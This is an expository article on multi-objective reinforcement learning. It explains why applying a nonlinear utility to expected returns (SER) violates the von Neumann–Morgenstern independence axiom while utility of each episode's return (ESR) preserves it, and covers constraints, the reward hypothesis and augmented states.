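# Utility Applied to Expected Returns in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning, and the Independence Axiom It Violates

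## Two ways to apply a utility function to several rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. In the standard version, each reward is a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead uses a list of numbers, one for each objective, because many tasks have conflicting objectives. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to balance safety, efficiency and passenger comfort.

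A list of numbers does not determine which behaviour is best, so designers usually choose a utility function that maps the list to one number for the agent to maximise. Because outcomes also depend on chance, the designer must decide whether to average the lists and then apply the utility function to the average, or apply the utility function to each outcome and then average the results. Unless the utility function is linear, the two procedures can rank the same behaviours differently. Unlike applying the utility function first, averaging first generally produces preferences that violate the independence axiom, one of the four conditions behind the theory of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s.

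### Policies, returns and utility functions

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and the action the agent takes there. In the multi-objective version every step also yields a reward vector **r**, with one component per objective. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives the probability of each action, and in the most general case these probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. One run of the process from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the reward vectors in an episode is its return vector:

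G = **r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It can be 1 in a short task with a fixed end. Because episodes involve chance, the same policy can produce different return vectors on different runs. E[G] is the probability-weighted average of these vectors, taken component by component.

With a single objective, two such averages are always comparable. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that this isn't true with two or more objectives, because one policy may do better on the first and worse on the second. The utility function u makes them comparable by converting each vector to a real number. Rodriguez-Soto's definition allows any such function, though most work assumes that more of any objective is better, other things equal.

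The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, which is the natural choice where each objective has a market price, but it does not fit every reasonable preference. In the survey's example, the owner of some mining equipment can send it to a place with only one mineral, a place with only another, or a place that has both but less in total. The owner might well prefer the third place because it goes some way towards satisfying clients of both kinds, yet there may be no set of weights under which it scores highest. Representing that preference requires a nonlinear u, and then it matters whether u is applied before or after taking the expectation.

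### Utility of the average, average of the utility

The two criteria have similar names and similar formulas:

Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

"Scalarised" means turned into a single number. Scalarised expected returns (SER) is the utility of the policy's average return vector. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) is the average, over episodes, of the utility of each episode's return vector. The usual advice is to use SER when the trade-off between objectives matters over many episodes, and ESR when the result of each episode matters. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) repeats the advice about SER.

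A small example shows how much the two ways can differ. Suppose an agent delivers food parcels to two households, and the return vector records how many parcels each household gets. The agent has two options. The first yields the return vector C = (1,1) for certain. The second, L, yields A = (4,0) if a fair coin lands heads and B = (0,4) if it lands tails. L is a lottery, which in decision theory means a probability distribution over outcomes, here return vectors. (A certain outcome is also a lottery, one that assigns it probability 1.) Let the utility function be u(x, y) = min(x, y), so that all that matters is how much the worse-off household receives.

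The coin's average return is ½(4,0) + ½(0,4) = (2,2), whose smaller component is 2. But heads and tails each have utility 0, so the average utility is 0.

| Option | Average return vector | SER value | ESR value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4,0) for certain | (4,0) | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0,4) for certain | (0,4) | 0 | 0 |
| C: (1,1) for certain | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| L: A or B on a fair coin | (2,2) | 2 | 0 |

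An agent that maximises SER therefore takes the coin, because its utility is 2 and the utility of one sure parcel for each household is 1. An agent that maximises ESR takes the sure parcels, because their utility is still 1 but the coin's is 0. No episode ends with the return (2,2), since one household gets nothing whichever way the coin falls. Yet under SER the coin is as good as a guaranteed two parcels for each household, while under ESR the coin has a utility of 0 and the guaranteed outcome has a utility of 2.

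Using the smaller component as the utility function may seem odd, since it ignores any gain to the household that is already ahead. Adding a small multiple of the total, say 0.01(x + y), fixes this without changing any ranking in the table. The result also doesn't depend on this particular function. The survey by Roijers and colleagues gives a similar example, in which the utility function multiplies the two objectives and the choice is between a sure (1,1) and an equal chance of (3,0) or (0,3). The gamble again ranks higher under SER but lower under ESR, where its utility is zero because one factor is always zero.

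The chance can also come from the agent. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one action is balanced and two others each favour one objective. The utility function is the sum of the logarithms of the returns. Under SER, choosing between the two one-sided actions with equal probability has a value of log 25, compared with log 16 for the balanced action. Under ESR, the same random choice has a value of only log 9, so the balanced action is best. Similarly, if the food-delivery agent could choose A, B or C directly, under SER it would toss a coin to choose between A and B, even though it values each at 0 when the outcome is certain.

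Whether SER values a gamble more highly than ESR does depends on the shape of the utility function. In both the delivery task and the *AETDICE* task the utility function is concave, meaning roughly that it favours evenly spread returns over extreme ones. For concave functions, the SER value of a lottery is never below its ESR value (Jensen's inequality), and for convex functions it is never above. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) uses the convex function u(x, y) = x² + y² to compare two lotteries. The first gives (4,3) or (2,3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1,3) with probability 0.9 and (10,2) with probability 0.1. SER prefers the first, at 18 against 12.02. ESR prefers the second, at 19.4 against 19, because squaring the 10 before averaging gives that unlikely return much more weight.

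### Why linear utility functions make no difference

All of this disappears when u is a weighted sum. Write u(G) = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a constant factor can move in or out of an average freely, so

E[w₁G₁ + w₂G₂] = w₁E[G₁] + w₂E[G₂].

The left side is ESR and the right side is SER. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in the running example, A is worth 2.8 and B is worth 1.2, and their average is 2. The average vector (2,2) is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2, which is also 2. The sure option C is worth 1. The coin is worth twice as much as C under any positive weights, so a designer who wants the agent to prefer C needs a nonlinear utility function.

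*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) discusses a third option alongside these two, which is to apply u to the reward vector at every step and add up the results. This is the right choice when the concern is a harmful combination of rewards at one moment, such as a dangerous dose on one day. All three methods agree for linear u. In the running example, the third gives the same values as ESR because each episode contains only one nonzero reward.

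### Where the two criteria came from

Averaging first, or SER, is the older approach in this field. Mertens and colleagues trace it to a 1982 paper by White and to the survey by Roijers and colleagues, which first appeared in 2013. The survey describes SER as standard in the literature and presents ESR as an alternative in its suggestions for future work. Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used ESR, which surprised them because many practical tasks seem to call for it. They mention a system for choosing drug treatments, where each patient goes through the treatment once and has no use for an average over many courses.

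Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé proposed what was, to their knowledge, the first learning method for ESR in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (2018). Their motivating task has the same structure as the coin. A cook has limited time to catch fish at the river and gather wood in the forest, and needs two pieces of wood to grill each fish. The utility is the number of fish the cook can grill, which is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down. A policy that spends half its episodes only fishing and the other half only gathering wood has a satisfactory SER value, because its average haul contains plenty of both. Its ESR value is 0, because the cook cannot grill a fish in any episode.

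The same paper suggests that the distinction may have gone unnoticed for so long because most researchers took over from multi-objective optimisation the assumption that they should compute the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy improves the average return on one objective without lowering it on another. Under that assumption, the question of whether people will use the policy once or many times never comes up. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) contrasts game theory, where most work used ESR, with planning and reinforcement learning, where nearly all of it used SER. It suggests that the difference may come from the models each field happened to study, since most games in the game theory literature are played once, whereas reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of decisions.

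Both criteria are in current use. Mertens and colleagues call SER "perhaps the most prevalent way to consider utility". Rodriguez-Soto works out conditions on u under which an optimal policy exists for each criterion, but describes ESR as badly understudied. Kim and colleagues have built an algorithm that can optimise either criterion from a fixed set of recorded data. It can also optimise combinations that apply one nonlinear function to each episode and a second to the resulting averages.

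### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries over any kind of outcome. The mixture pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The coin in the example is the lottery ½A + ½B, which differs from getting the vector (2,2) for certain. Modern textbooks state the theorem with four axioms.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Continuity means that if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Independence means that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for every lottery Z and every probability p above zero.

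The independence axiom seems obvious in a simple example. A traveller prefers Lisbon to Oslo. Both flights have the same one-in-ten risk of cancellation, and she stays at home if her flight is cancelled. The risk should make no difference to which ticket she buys, because she is at home either way if the flight is cancelled, and otherwise she is still choosing between Lisbon and Oslo.

The other axioms can also be disputed. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. A company violates continuity if it cares about its environmental impact only when this costs it no profit, because even the smallest risk to profit then outweighs any environmental gain. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, report that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence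 explicitly in their book, which confused readers until Malinvaud explained it in 1952. The axiom first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function v from outcomes to real numbers exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average value of v. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Demski sums this up by calling rational decision making "best-average-case decision making", where the average is taken over the utilities of the outcomes. ESR has exactly this form, with return vectors as the outcomes and u as v.

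SER as written does not have this form, but some other function v might still produce the same ranking. SER satisfies completeness and transitivity because it ranks lotteries by a real number. It also satisfies continuity whenever u is continuous, as the smaller-component function is. For such u, a suitable v therefore exists if and only if SER satisfies independence.

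## Why utility of the average breaks independence

In the delivery task, an agent that maximises SER prefers C, which gives each household one parcel for certain, to A, which gives the first household four parcels and the second none. Now suppose the agent gets the option it chose if a fair coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, it gets B, four parcels for the second household, whatever it chose. Independence requires the agent to still choose C.

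| Option | Average return vector | SER value | ESR value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| A | (4,0) | 0 | 0 |
| ½C + ½B | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ½A + ½B | (2,2) | 2 | 0 |

Under SER the order reverses. C beats A by 1 to 0, but the mixture containing A beats the mixture containing C by 2 to 0.5. A scores 0 alone because the second household gets nothing. In the average, B's four parcels make up for that, even though the second household receives none of them when the coin lands heads. Under ESR the mixture containing C stays ahead.

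The reversal does not require a fair coin. Let p be the probability that the agent gets the option it chose. Choosing C gives an average of (p, 4 − 3p), with a utility of p. Choosing A gives (4p, 4 − 4p), with a utility equal to the smaller of the two. A has the higher utility when p is between 0 and 0.8, the two tie at 0.8, and C has the higher utility above that. So the agent switches from C to A once the chance of B exceeds one in five. The reversal also persists when the better-off household counts for something. If the utility function includes an extra term 0.01(x + y), the fair-coin mixture containing C is worth 0.53 and the one containing A is worth 2.04.

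It follows that no function v of return vectors can reproduce this ranking by averaging.

### Which utility functions satisfy independence

Some nonlinear utility functions cause no such reversal. To say which, let **x** stand for a whole average return vector, and let **w**·**x** be the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … with fixed weights. Suppose that u is continuous, that its domain contains every average of the vectors in it, and that the agent ranks all lotteries over those vectors. Then SER satisfies independence if and only if

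u(**x**) = g(**w**·**x**)

for some weights **w** and some strictly increasing function g. In other words, u may attach any numbers it likes to average return vectors, as long as it puts them in the same order as a weighted sum.

One half of the proof is short. Take lotteries with averages **x** and **y**, and mix each with a lottery whose average is **z**, keeping probability p for the original. The difference between the weighted sums of the two mixtures is

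**w**·(p**x** + (1−p)**z**) − **w**·(p**y** + (1−p)**z**) = p(**w**·**x** − **w**·**y**).

The **z** terms cancel, and multiplying by a positive p does not change the sign. So the mixtures have the same order as the original lotteries, and an increasing g preserves that order.

For the other half, suppose that SER satisfies independence. Since u is continuous, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then supplies a function v whose average ranks lotteries as SER does. But SER depends on a lottery only through its average return vector, so the agent is indifferent between any lottery and the certainty of getting its average. The two must therefore have the same average v:

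v(p**x** + (1−p)**y**) = p v(**x**) + (1−p) v(**y**).

So the graph of v is straight along every line between two points, and the only functions with that property are weighted sums plus a constant, v(**x**) = **w**·**x** + c. Because u and v rank outcomes that are certain the same way, u(**x**) is higher than u(**y**) exactly when **w**·**x** is higher than **w**·**y**. Hence u depends only on **w**·**x** and increases with it, as the condition states.

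With two objectives, a contour connects all the average return vectors that have the same utility, as a contour on a map connects points of equal height. The condition holds when the contours are parallel straight lines. The contours of min(x, y) are L-shaped, with the corner where the two households get the same return, and those of the product xy are curves.

Independence can fail even when the contours of u are straight, if they fan out. Suppose that the two objectives are parcels delivered and hours worked, and that u divides the average number of parcels by the average number of hours. Three parcels in one hour is a rate of 3, which beats ten parcels in five hours, a rate of 2. An equal mixture of the first option and a breakdown that wastes five hours and delivers nothing averages 1.5 parcels in 3 hours, a rate of 0.5. The same mixture with the second option averages 5 parcels in 5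 hours, a rate of 1, so the order reverses. Yet a mixture of two options with the same rate always has that rate too, so an agent can violate independence while being indifferent to mixing options it ranks equally.

### What the condition allows and forbids

The function exp(**w**·**x**) is nonlinear but does not violate independence under SER. Because the exponential is increasing, the agent behaves exactly as if u were the weighted sum. Under ESR, the exponential can change the agent's choices. Suppose the weights are ½ and ½, and the agent can choose a sure (2,2) or an equal chance of (0,0) and (4,4). Both options have an SER value of e², about 7.4. The sure option has the same value under ESR, but the gamble's ESR value is about 27.8, because the exponential is applied before averaging and raises the value of the better outcome much more.

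Any strictly increasing transformation of u leaves the SER ranking unchanged. For positive returns, the product xy and its logarithm, log x + log y, therefore give the same SER ranking. Since the product violates independence, its logarithm does too.

With only one objective there is nothing to trade off, and every strictly increasing u satisfies the condition with a weight of 1. Such a u therefore cannot make an SER agent cautious. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the example of someone who prefers a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an SER agent with a strictly increasing u takes it, however concave u is. An ESR agent whose u is the square root declines it, because √5 is about 2.24 and the gamble's expected utility is half of √11, or about 1.66.

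A utility function that peaks at a target value violates independence even with one objective. For example, u(x) = −(x − 5)² is highest when the average return is 5. A sure 4 has utility −1 and a sure 8 has utility −9, so the agent prefers the 4. Mixing each equally with a return of 0 gives averages of 2 and 4, with utilities of −9 and −1, so the agent now prefers the mixture containing the 8. A fair coin flip between 0 and 10 has the maximum utility of 0, because its average is 5, although the agent values each of those returns at −25.

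A flat stretch in u also violates independence. If u stops rising at 10, the agent is indifferent between a sure 10 and a sure 12. But mixing each equally with 0 gives averages of 5 and 6, so the agent prefers the mixture with 12.

The direction in which the contours curve determines whether the agent likes mixing. If u is concave, a coin toss between two equally good options is never worse than either, and it can be much better, as with A and B. If u is convex, the coin toss is never better. For u(x, y) = x² + y², A and B are each worth 16, but a fair coin toss between them is worth only 8. Independence fails here as well. A is slightly better than a sure (0, 3.9), which is worth about 15.2. But an equal mix of A and B gives (2, 2), worth 8, while an equal mix of (0, 3.9) and B gives (0, 3.95), worth about 15.6.

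Independence requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either, so it rules out both preferring the mixture and dispreferring it. The axiom's critics and defenders disagree about whether a taste for mixing can be reasonable.

### Strict priorities and constraints

Two common ways of handling several objectives don't use a continuous utility function. One ranks the objectives in strict order of priority, and the other maximises one objective while keeping another above a limit. Both protect one objective from being traded away, but they affect the axioms differently.

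A lexicographic order ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. It satisfies independence when applied to average returns. Mixing two options with the same third option multiplies the difference between their average returns in every objective by p, so the first objective in which they differ stays the same, and the same option is still ahead in it.

Continuity fails, however, if the first household has strict priority over the second. Then (1,1) is better than (1,0), which is better than (0,4). Continuity requires some mixture of (1,1) and (0,4) to be equally good as (1,0). But any chance of (0,4) brings the first household's average below 1, which makes the mixture worse than (1,0). With no chance of (0,4), the agent has (1,1) for certain, which is better than (1,0), so no mixture is equally good.

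Rodriguez-Soto notes that no utility function can represent a lexicographic order. If both components range over the real numbers from 0 to 1, such a function would need a separate interval of utilities for each value of the first component, to hold the different values of the second. Because these intervals could not overlap, each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible, since there are uncountably many values of the first component and only countably many rational numbers.

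Hausner generalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in 1954 by dropping the continuity axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state his result that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they rank lotteries by the average of a utility vector, compared lexicographically. They are motivated by safety and consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If the preferences among safe lotteries satisfy all four axioms, a two-component utility vector is enough. The agent first compares the probabilities of staying safe, and compares expected utility only when those are equal.

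A constraint on an expected return can violate both axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give an example in which the agent chooses between two actions, L and R, twice in a row. There are two rewards, and their totals depend on the pair of actions:

| Actions | Total of the main reward | Total of the constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
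| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent maximises the average main reward, on condition that the average constrained reward is at least 0. It prefers any lottery that meets this condition to any lottery that does not. Consider an even chance of RL and RR. Its averages are (0.5, 0), so it just meets the condition. LL gives (1, −1) and does not, so the agent prefers the even chance. Now mix each option equally with RR:

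- The even chance of RL and RR becomes (0.25, 0.5).
- LL becomes (0.5, 0).

Both mixtures now meet the condition, because RR earns more constrained reward than required and the surplus makes up for LL's shortfall. The agent therefore prefers the mixture containing LL, which has the higher main reward. The agent's preference between the delivery lotteries reverses in the same way if it maximises the first household's average subject to the second household's average being at least 1. Only C meets the constraint unmixed, so the agent prefers it to A. After each is mixed with B, both meet the constraint, and the agent prefers the mixture with A because the first household averages 2 instead of 0.5.

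The same table shows a failure of continuity. The even chance of RL and RR is better than an even chance of LR and RR, whose averages are (0, 0), and that is better than LL, which breaks the constraint. But if the agent mixes any amount of LL into the best lottery, the average constrained reward falls below 0, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as the middle lottery. Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst lottery in their version of this argument and call it infeasible. This must be a slip, since RR earns a constrained reward of 1, but the argument works if LL replaces RR as the worst lottery.

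Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite task with lexicographic rewards, under a condition that corresponds to discounting, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. The same is true with a single reward. Under a constraint, however, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. In the two-step task, RR is the only pair of actions that meets the constraint by itself, and it earns a main reward of 0. By choosing RL and RR half the time each, the agent averages 0.5. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the constraint violating independence, which the lexicographic order satisfies.

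### Which objectives a single reward can express

A scalar Markov reward is a single number that depends only on the agent's latest step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of such a reward.

Bowling and colleagues show that preferences over lotteries of histories correspond to a scalar Markov reward if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under this fifth axiom, adding the same step to the beginning of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount, and it may vary between steps.

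The theorem separates two reasons why an objective may have no scalar Markov reward. An SER objective whose contours are not parallel straight lines violates independence. Giving the reward function a memory does not help, because an average of any function of the history would satisfy independence. If an objective satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth, the designer can still always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it causes, though that reward may depend on the entire history.

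An ESR objective with a nonlinear u typically can't be expressed as the expected return of a scalar Markov reward. For a single objective, Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two scalar Markov rewards can rank all possible histories the same way only if one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to, for example, the logarithm of another reward's return.

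Their result on several objectives gives another way to derive the g(**w**·**x**) condition. It applies to any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on the various objectives. If a single reward function can produce the same ranking in the same environment, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Such a reward function therefore exists exactly when the ranking matches a function of the form g(**w**·**x**).

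The theorem differs from the proof above because it uses only the lotteries over return vectors that some policy in the given environment can produce, whereas the proof lets the agent compare all lotteries over return vectors. Skalse and Abate describe the theorem as a reinforcement learning analogue of a well-known theorem about social choice by the economist John Harsanyi.

The result also covers specific rules, which a single reward can represent only in degenerate cases. Ranking policies by their lowest expected return, as in the delivery task, fits a single reward only if the same objective is lowest under every policy. A lexicographic ranking fits only if all the rewards that matter are equivalent or exactly opposed. A constraint fits if no policy exceeds the threshold, every policy meets it, or the two rewards rank all policies alike.

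All this holds only if the reward must rank every policy correctly. If a designer only wants to make one deterministic policy optimal, and that policy depends only on the current state, some scalar Markov reward will always do it. Skalse and Abate reject this weaker standard because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters too.

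Even the weaker standard is a problem for SER when the best policy randomises. If the delivery agent can choose A, B or C directly, its best policy is to toss a fair coin between A and B. No single reward makes this the only best policy. A weighted sum with equal weights gives A, B and every mixture of them the same score, so tossing the coin is optimal, but so is always choosing A. With unequal weights, tossing the coin is not optimal.

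*The Reward Hypothesis is False* concludes from such tasks that Sutton's hypothesis fails, since many natural goals cannot be expressed as a scalar Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues give a more qualified answer. They regard the axioms as properties of rational preferences and say that constrained tasks do not always respect their notion of goals and purposes. I don't think the two papers disagree about the mathematics, only about whether a preference that violates independence should count as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same theorem to argue that designers should know what they may be giving up when they write down a reward function.

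### How much more SER can express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper calls SER "outer" and ESR "inner" multi-objective reinforcement learning, because SER applies the utility function outside the expectation and ESR applies it inside.

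When the designer may choose any number of rewards and any function u, SER is more expressive than ESR. Suppose there is one reward component for every possible transition, meaning a combination of state, action and next state. The average return vector then shows how often the policy makes each transition, with later occurrences counting for less. Subramani and colleagues prove that two policies have the same average return vector exactly when they give the same probability to every course of events. Any function of those probabilities can therefore be written as a function of the average return vector. The average utility of an episode is one such function, so SER can reproduce every ESR ranking.

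Some scalarised expected returns (SER) objectives cannot be written as an average of utility over episodes. For example, an SER objective can require an event to have a probability of at least one half and be indifferent to anything above that. An average cannot express this, because if the event raises the average, making it more likely always raises the average further. The requirement also violates independence, under which two equally good options stay equally good when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Probabilities of 1 and 0.6 are equally good, but if the agent mixes each equally with an option under which the event never happens, they fall to 0.5 and 0.3, and only the first meets the requirement.

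This extra power depends heavily on the freedom to add rewards. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions would need 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 reward components, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that specifying and optimising so many may be infeasible. If the rewards are fixed, SER is not more expressive than ESR. In the delivery task, whose only reward components are the two parcel counts, no SER objective can distinguish the coin from a sure (2,2), although ESR can. To get the ESR ranking from SER, the designer would have to add a third reward equal to the smaller of the two counts in each episode and maximise its average.

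Their comparison also covers only policies that depend on the current state, and they do not establish how hard the more expressive objectives are to optimise. Skalse and Abate are fairly optimistic about optimising smooth functions. If u is differentiable, an algorithm can estimate how each expected return changes with the policy's parameters, combine these estimates according to the slope of u, and adjust the policy to increase u. An agent may therefore still be able to learn to pursue an objective that has no scalar reward.

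The more immediate difficulty is with reward learning, in which a system infers the reward from human judgements or behaviour instead of taking it from a designer. Most such methods fit a scalar Markov reward. Someone who wants both households to do well over many deliveries may value average returns nonlinearly, and a scalar Markov reward cannot represent that preference, however much data is collected.

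## Why utility of each episode keeps independence, and what it gives up

Under ESR, the value of a lottery X over return vectors is a sum with one term for each vector g that X can produce:

U(X) = Σ P_X(g) u(g)

The utilities u(g) are the same for every lottery, and only the probabilities change. U is therefore linear in the probabilities, however sharply u curves. The mixture pX + (1−p)Z produces g with probability pP_X(g) + (1−p)P_Z(g), and putting this into the sum gives

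U(pX + (1−p)Z) = pU(X) + (1−p)U(Z).

The value of this mixture minus the value of pY + (1−p)Z is p(U(X) − U(Y)), because the terms for Z cancel. Since p is positive, the mixtures have the same order as X and Y, as independence requires.

This argument holds for any u, including concave, convex and discontinuous functions, as long as the averages exist. For example, if u is 1 when both households get at least one parcel and 0 otherwise, the ESR value is the probability that both get at least one.

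An ESR agent also never gains by randomising, because the value of a mixture lies between the values of its parts. If the delivery agent can choose A, B or C directly, it chooses C.

### Remembering the accrued reward

The outcomes in this proof are the return vectors of whole episodes, so to act on its ESR ranking, an agent partway through an episode usually has to remember the return it has collected so far.

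Suppose the delivery agent makes two rounds. In the first, chance decides which household gets four parcels, so the agent collects either (4,0) or (0,4). In the second, the agent decides which household gets another four. Vamplew and Foale use a task with these rewards in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, again with the smaller component as the utility. An agent that remembers the first round gives the second four parcels to the other household, so every episode ends with (4,4) and a utility of 4. An agent that looks only at the current state cannot tell which household got the first four. Whatever it does, including tossing a coin, it ends half its episodes with (8,0) or (0,8), so its average utility is 2.

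The reward collected so far is the accrued reward:

**r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹**r**ₜ₋₁

Adding the accrued reward to the state gives an augmented state. The agent does not need to remember the order in which rewards arrived, because its final return is the accrued reward plus the discounted rewards still to come, and the probabilities of those future rewards depend on the past only through the current state.

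If you recorded only the second round, this agent would seem to change its mind, preferring (0,4) in some episodes and (4,0) in others. It does not violate independence, because it compares the returns of whole episodes, which are (4,4) and (8,0) in the first case and (4,4) and (0,8) in the second.

Under SER, an agent can forget the first round without losing utility. If it tosses a fair coin in the second round, its average return is (4,4), so its SER value is 4, the same as that of an agent that remembers. More generally, any policy's average return vector can be matched by a randomised policy that uses only the current state and, if the task has a fixed end, the time left. An SER agent that can't randomise may still need the memory. If it always gives the second four parcels to the same household, it averages (2,6) or (6,2), with a utility of 2.

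Some tasks do not need an augmented state even under ESR. In the one-step delivery task, for example, the accrued reward is always zero when the agent chooses.

### Rewards after deployment

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, to update its running total. Earlier work had overlooked this practical consequence. An agent with a single, ordinary reward needs no rewards after training, because its policy needs only the state.

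This is not a problem in a video game or in online trading, where the same reward signal is available during and after training, but it can be a serious problem for robots. Researchers have used thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to measure success when training robots to fold clothes and open doors. A robot with an ordinary reward doesn't need this equipment after training, but one with an augmented state needs it wherever it works, and will lose track of its accrued reward if a sensor fails.

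One remedy is a reward model, a program that learns to predict the reward from the state, the action and the next state. This is easier than most reward modelling because the designer can train it on true rewards instead of inferring them from human preferences. But such a model typically predicts the average reward. In the two-round task it predicts (2,2) for the first round, which never occurs, so an agent trained on true rewards has never encountered this accrued reward in training. The agent also cannot tell from it which household got the parcels, so it still gets the second round wrong half the time.

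The best policy may depend on whether the true rewards will be available after deployment. Vamplew and Foale add a safe route that always ends with (3,3). An agent that will see its rewards should take the risky route, which is worth 4 to it, but an agent that will not see them should take the safe route, because the risky route is worth only 2 to it and the safe route is worth 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the reward model instead of the true rewards throughout the agent's training.

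This works in their example but can go wrong elsewhere. In the original one-step task, the model would predict (2,2) for the coin. An agent trained on that prediction would give the coin a utility of 2 and prefer it to a sure (1,1), although the coin's true ESR value is 0. The error arises because averaging the rewards before applying u gives the SER value instead of the ESR value. It would be safer to use the model's predictions only for the agent's running total and to calculate utility during training from the true rewards.

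### Why the ordinary recursion fails

Most reinforcement learning is based on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore start with the last step and work backwards without considering how the agent reached each state.

The method works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. It fails when u is nonlinear, since u(x + y) generally differs from u(x) + u(y). Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example in which the utility is the product of two returns. The agent can choose a future return of (1,1) or (10,0). If it has collected nothing so far, it should choose (1,1), since the products are 1 and 0. But if it has already collected (0,10), it should choose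 (10,0), since the totals are (1,11) and (10,10), whose products are 11 and 100.

They restore the recursion by making the value depend on the state s, the accrued reward R and the number of steps left, t. When no steps are left, the value is u(R). Before that, in a task of T steps,

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ**r**(s, a), t − 1).

The utility function appears only at the end of the episode, and every earlier step takes an average and then a maximum. In the two-round task, for example, the value after (4,0) is the larger of u(8,0) = 0 and u(4,4) = 4, which is 4. The value after (0,4) is also 4, so the average at the start is 4.

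Working backwards like this requires a property very close to independence. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls it indifference to mixtures. If one set of futures is at least as good as another from every augmented state, it must remain so when chance picks the state. Expected utilities always have this property, but SER with the smaller component as utility does not, because the order of C and A reverses after mixing each of them with B. The paper proves that for any criterion without the property, there is a task in which choosing the best action at each step, given an optimal plan for the rest, is not optimal.

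### What discounting adds

With discounting, the agent needs to know the time as well as its accrued reward, because the same future rewards count for less the later they come. This is why the recursion above includes the time. For example, let u(x, y) = log(1 + x) + log(1 + y). This function ranks (2,2) above (7,0), since 3 × 3 is more than 8 × 1. If γ is ½ and both returns come one step later, they become (1,1) and (3.5,0), and u ranks (3.5,0) higher, since 4.5 × 1 is more than 2 × 2.

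Ávila Pires and colleagues use a running total that can make the time unnecessary. At each step they add the new reward to the total and divide by γ, which keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. The agent can then ignore the time if multiplying all returns by γ never changes its ranking of lotteries. Under ESR, this holds when

u(γ**x**) = αu(**x**) + (1 − α)u(**0**)

for some constant α between 0 and 1. The smaller component meets the condition with α = γ, and the product of two returns meets it with α = γ². The logarithmic function above does not.

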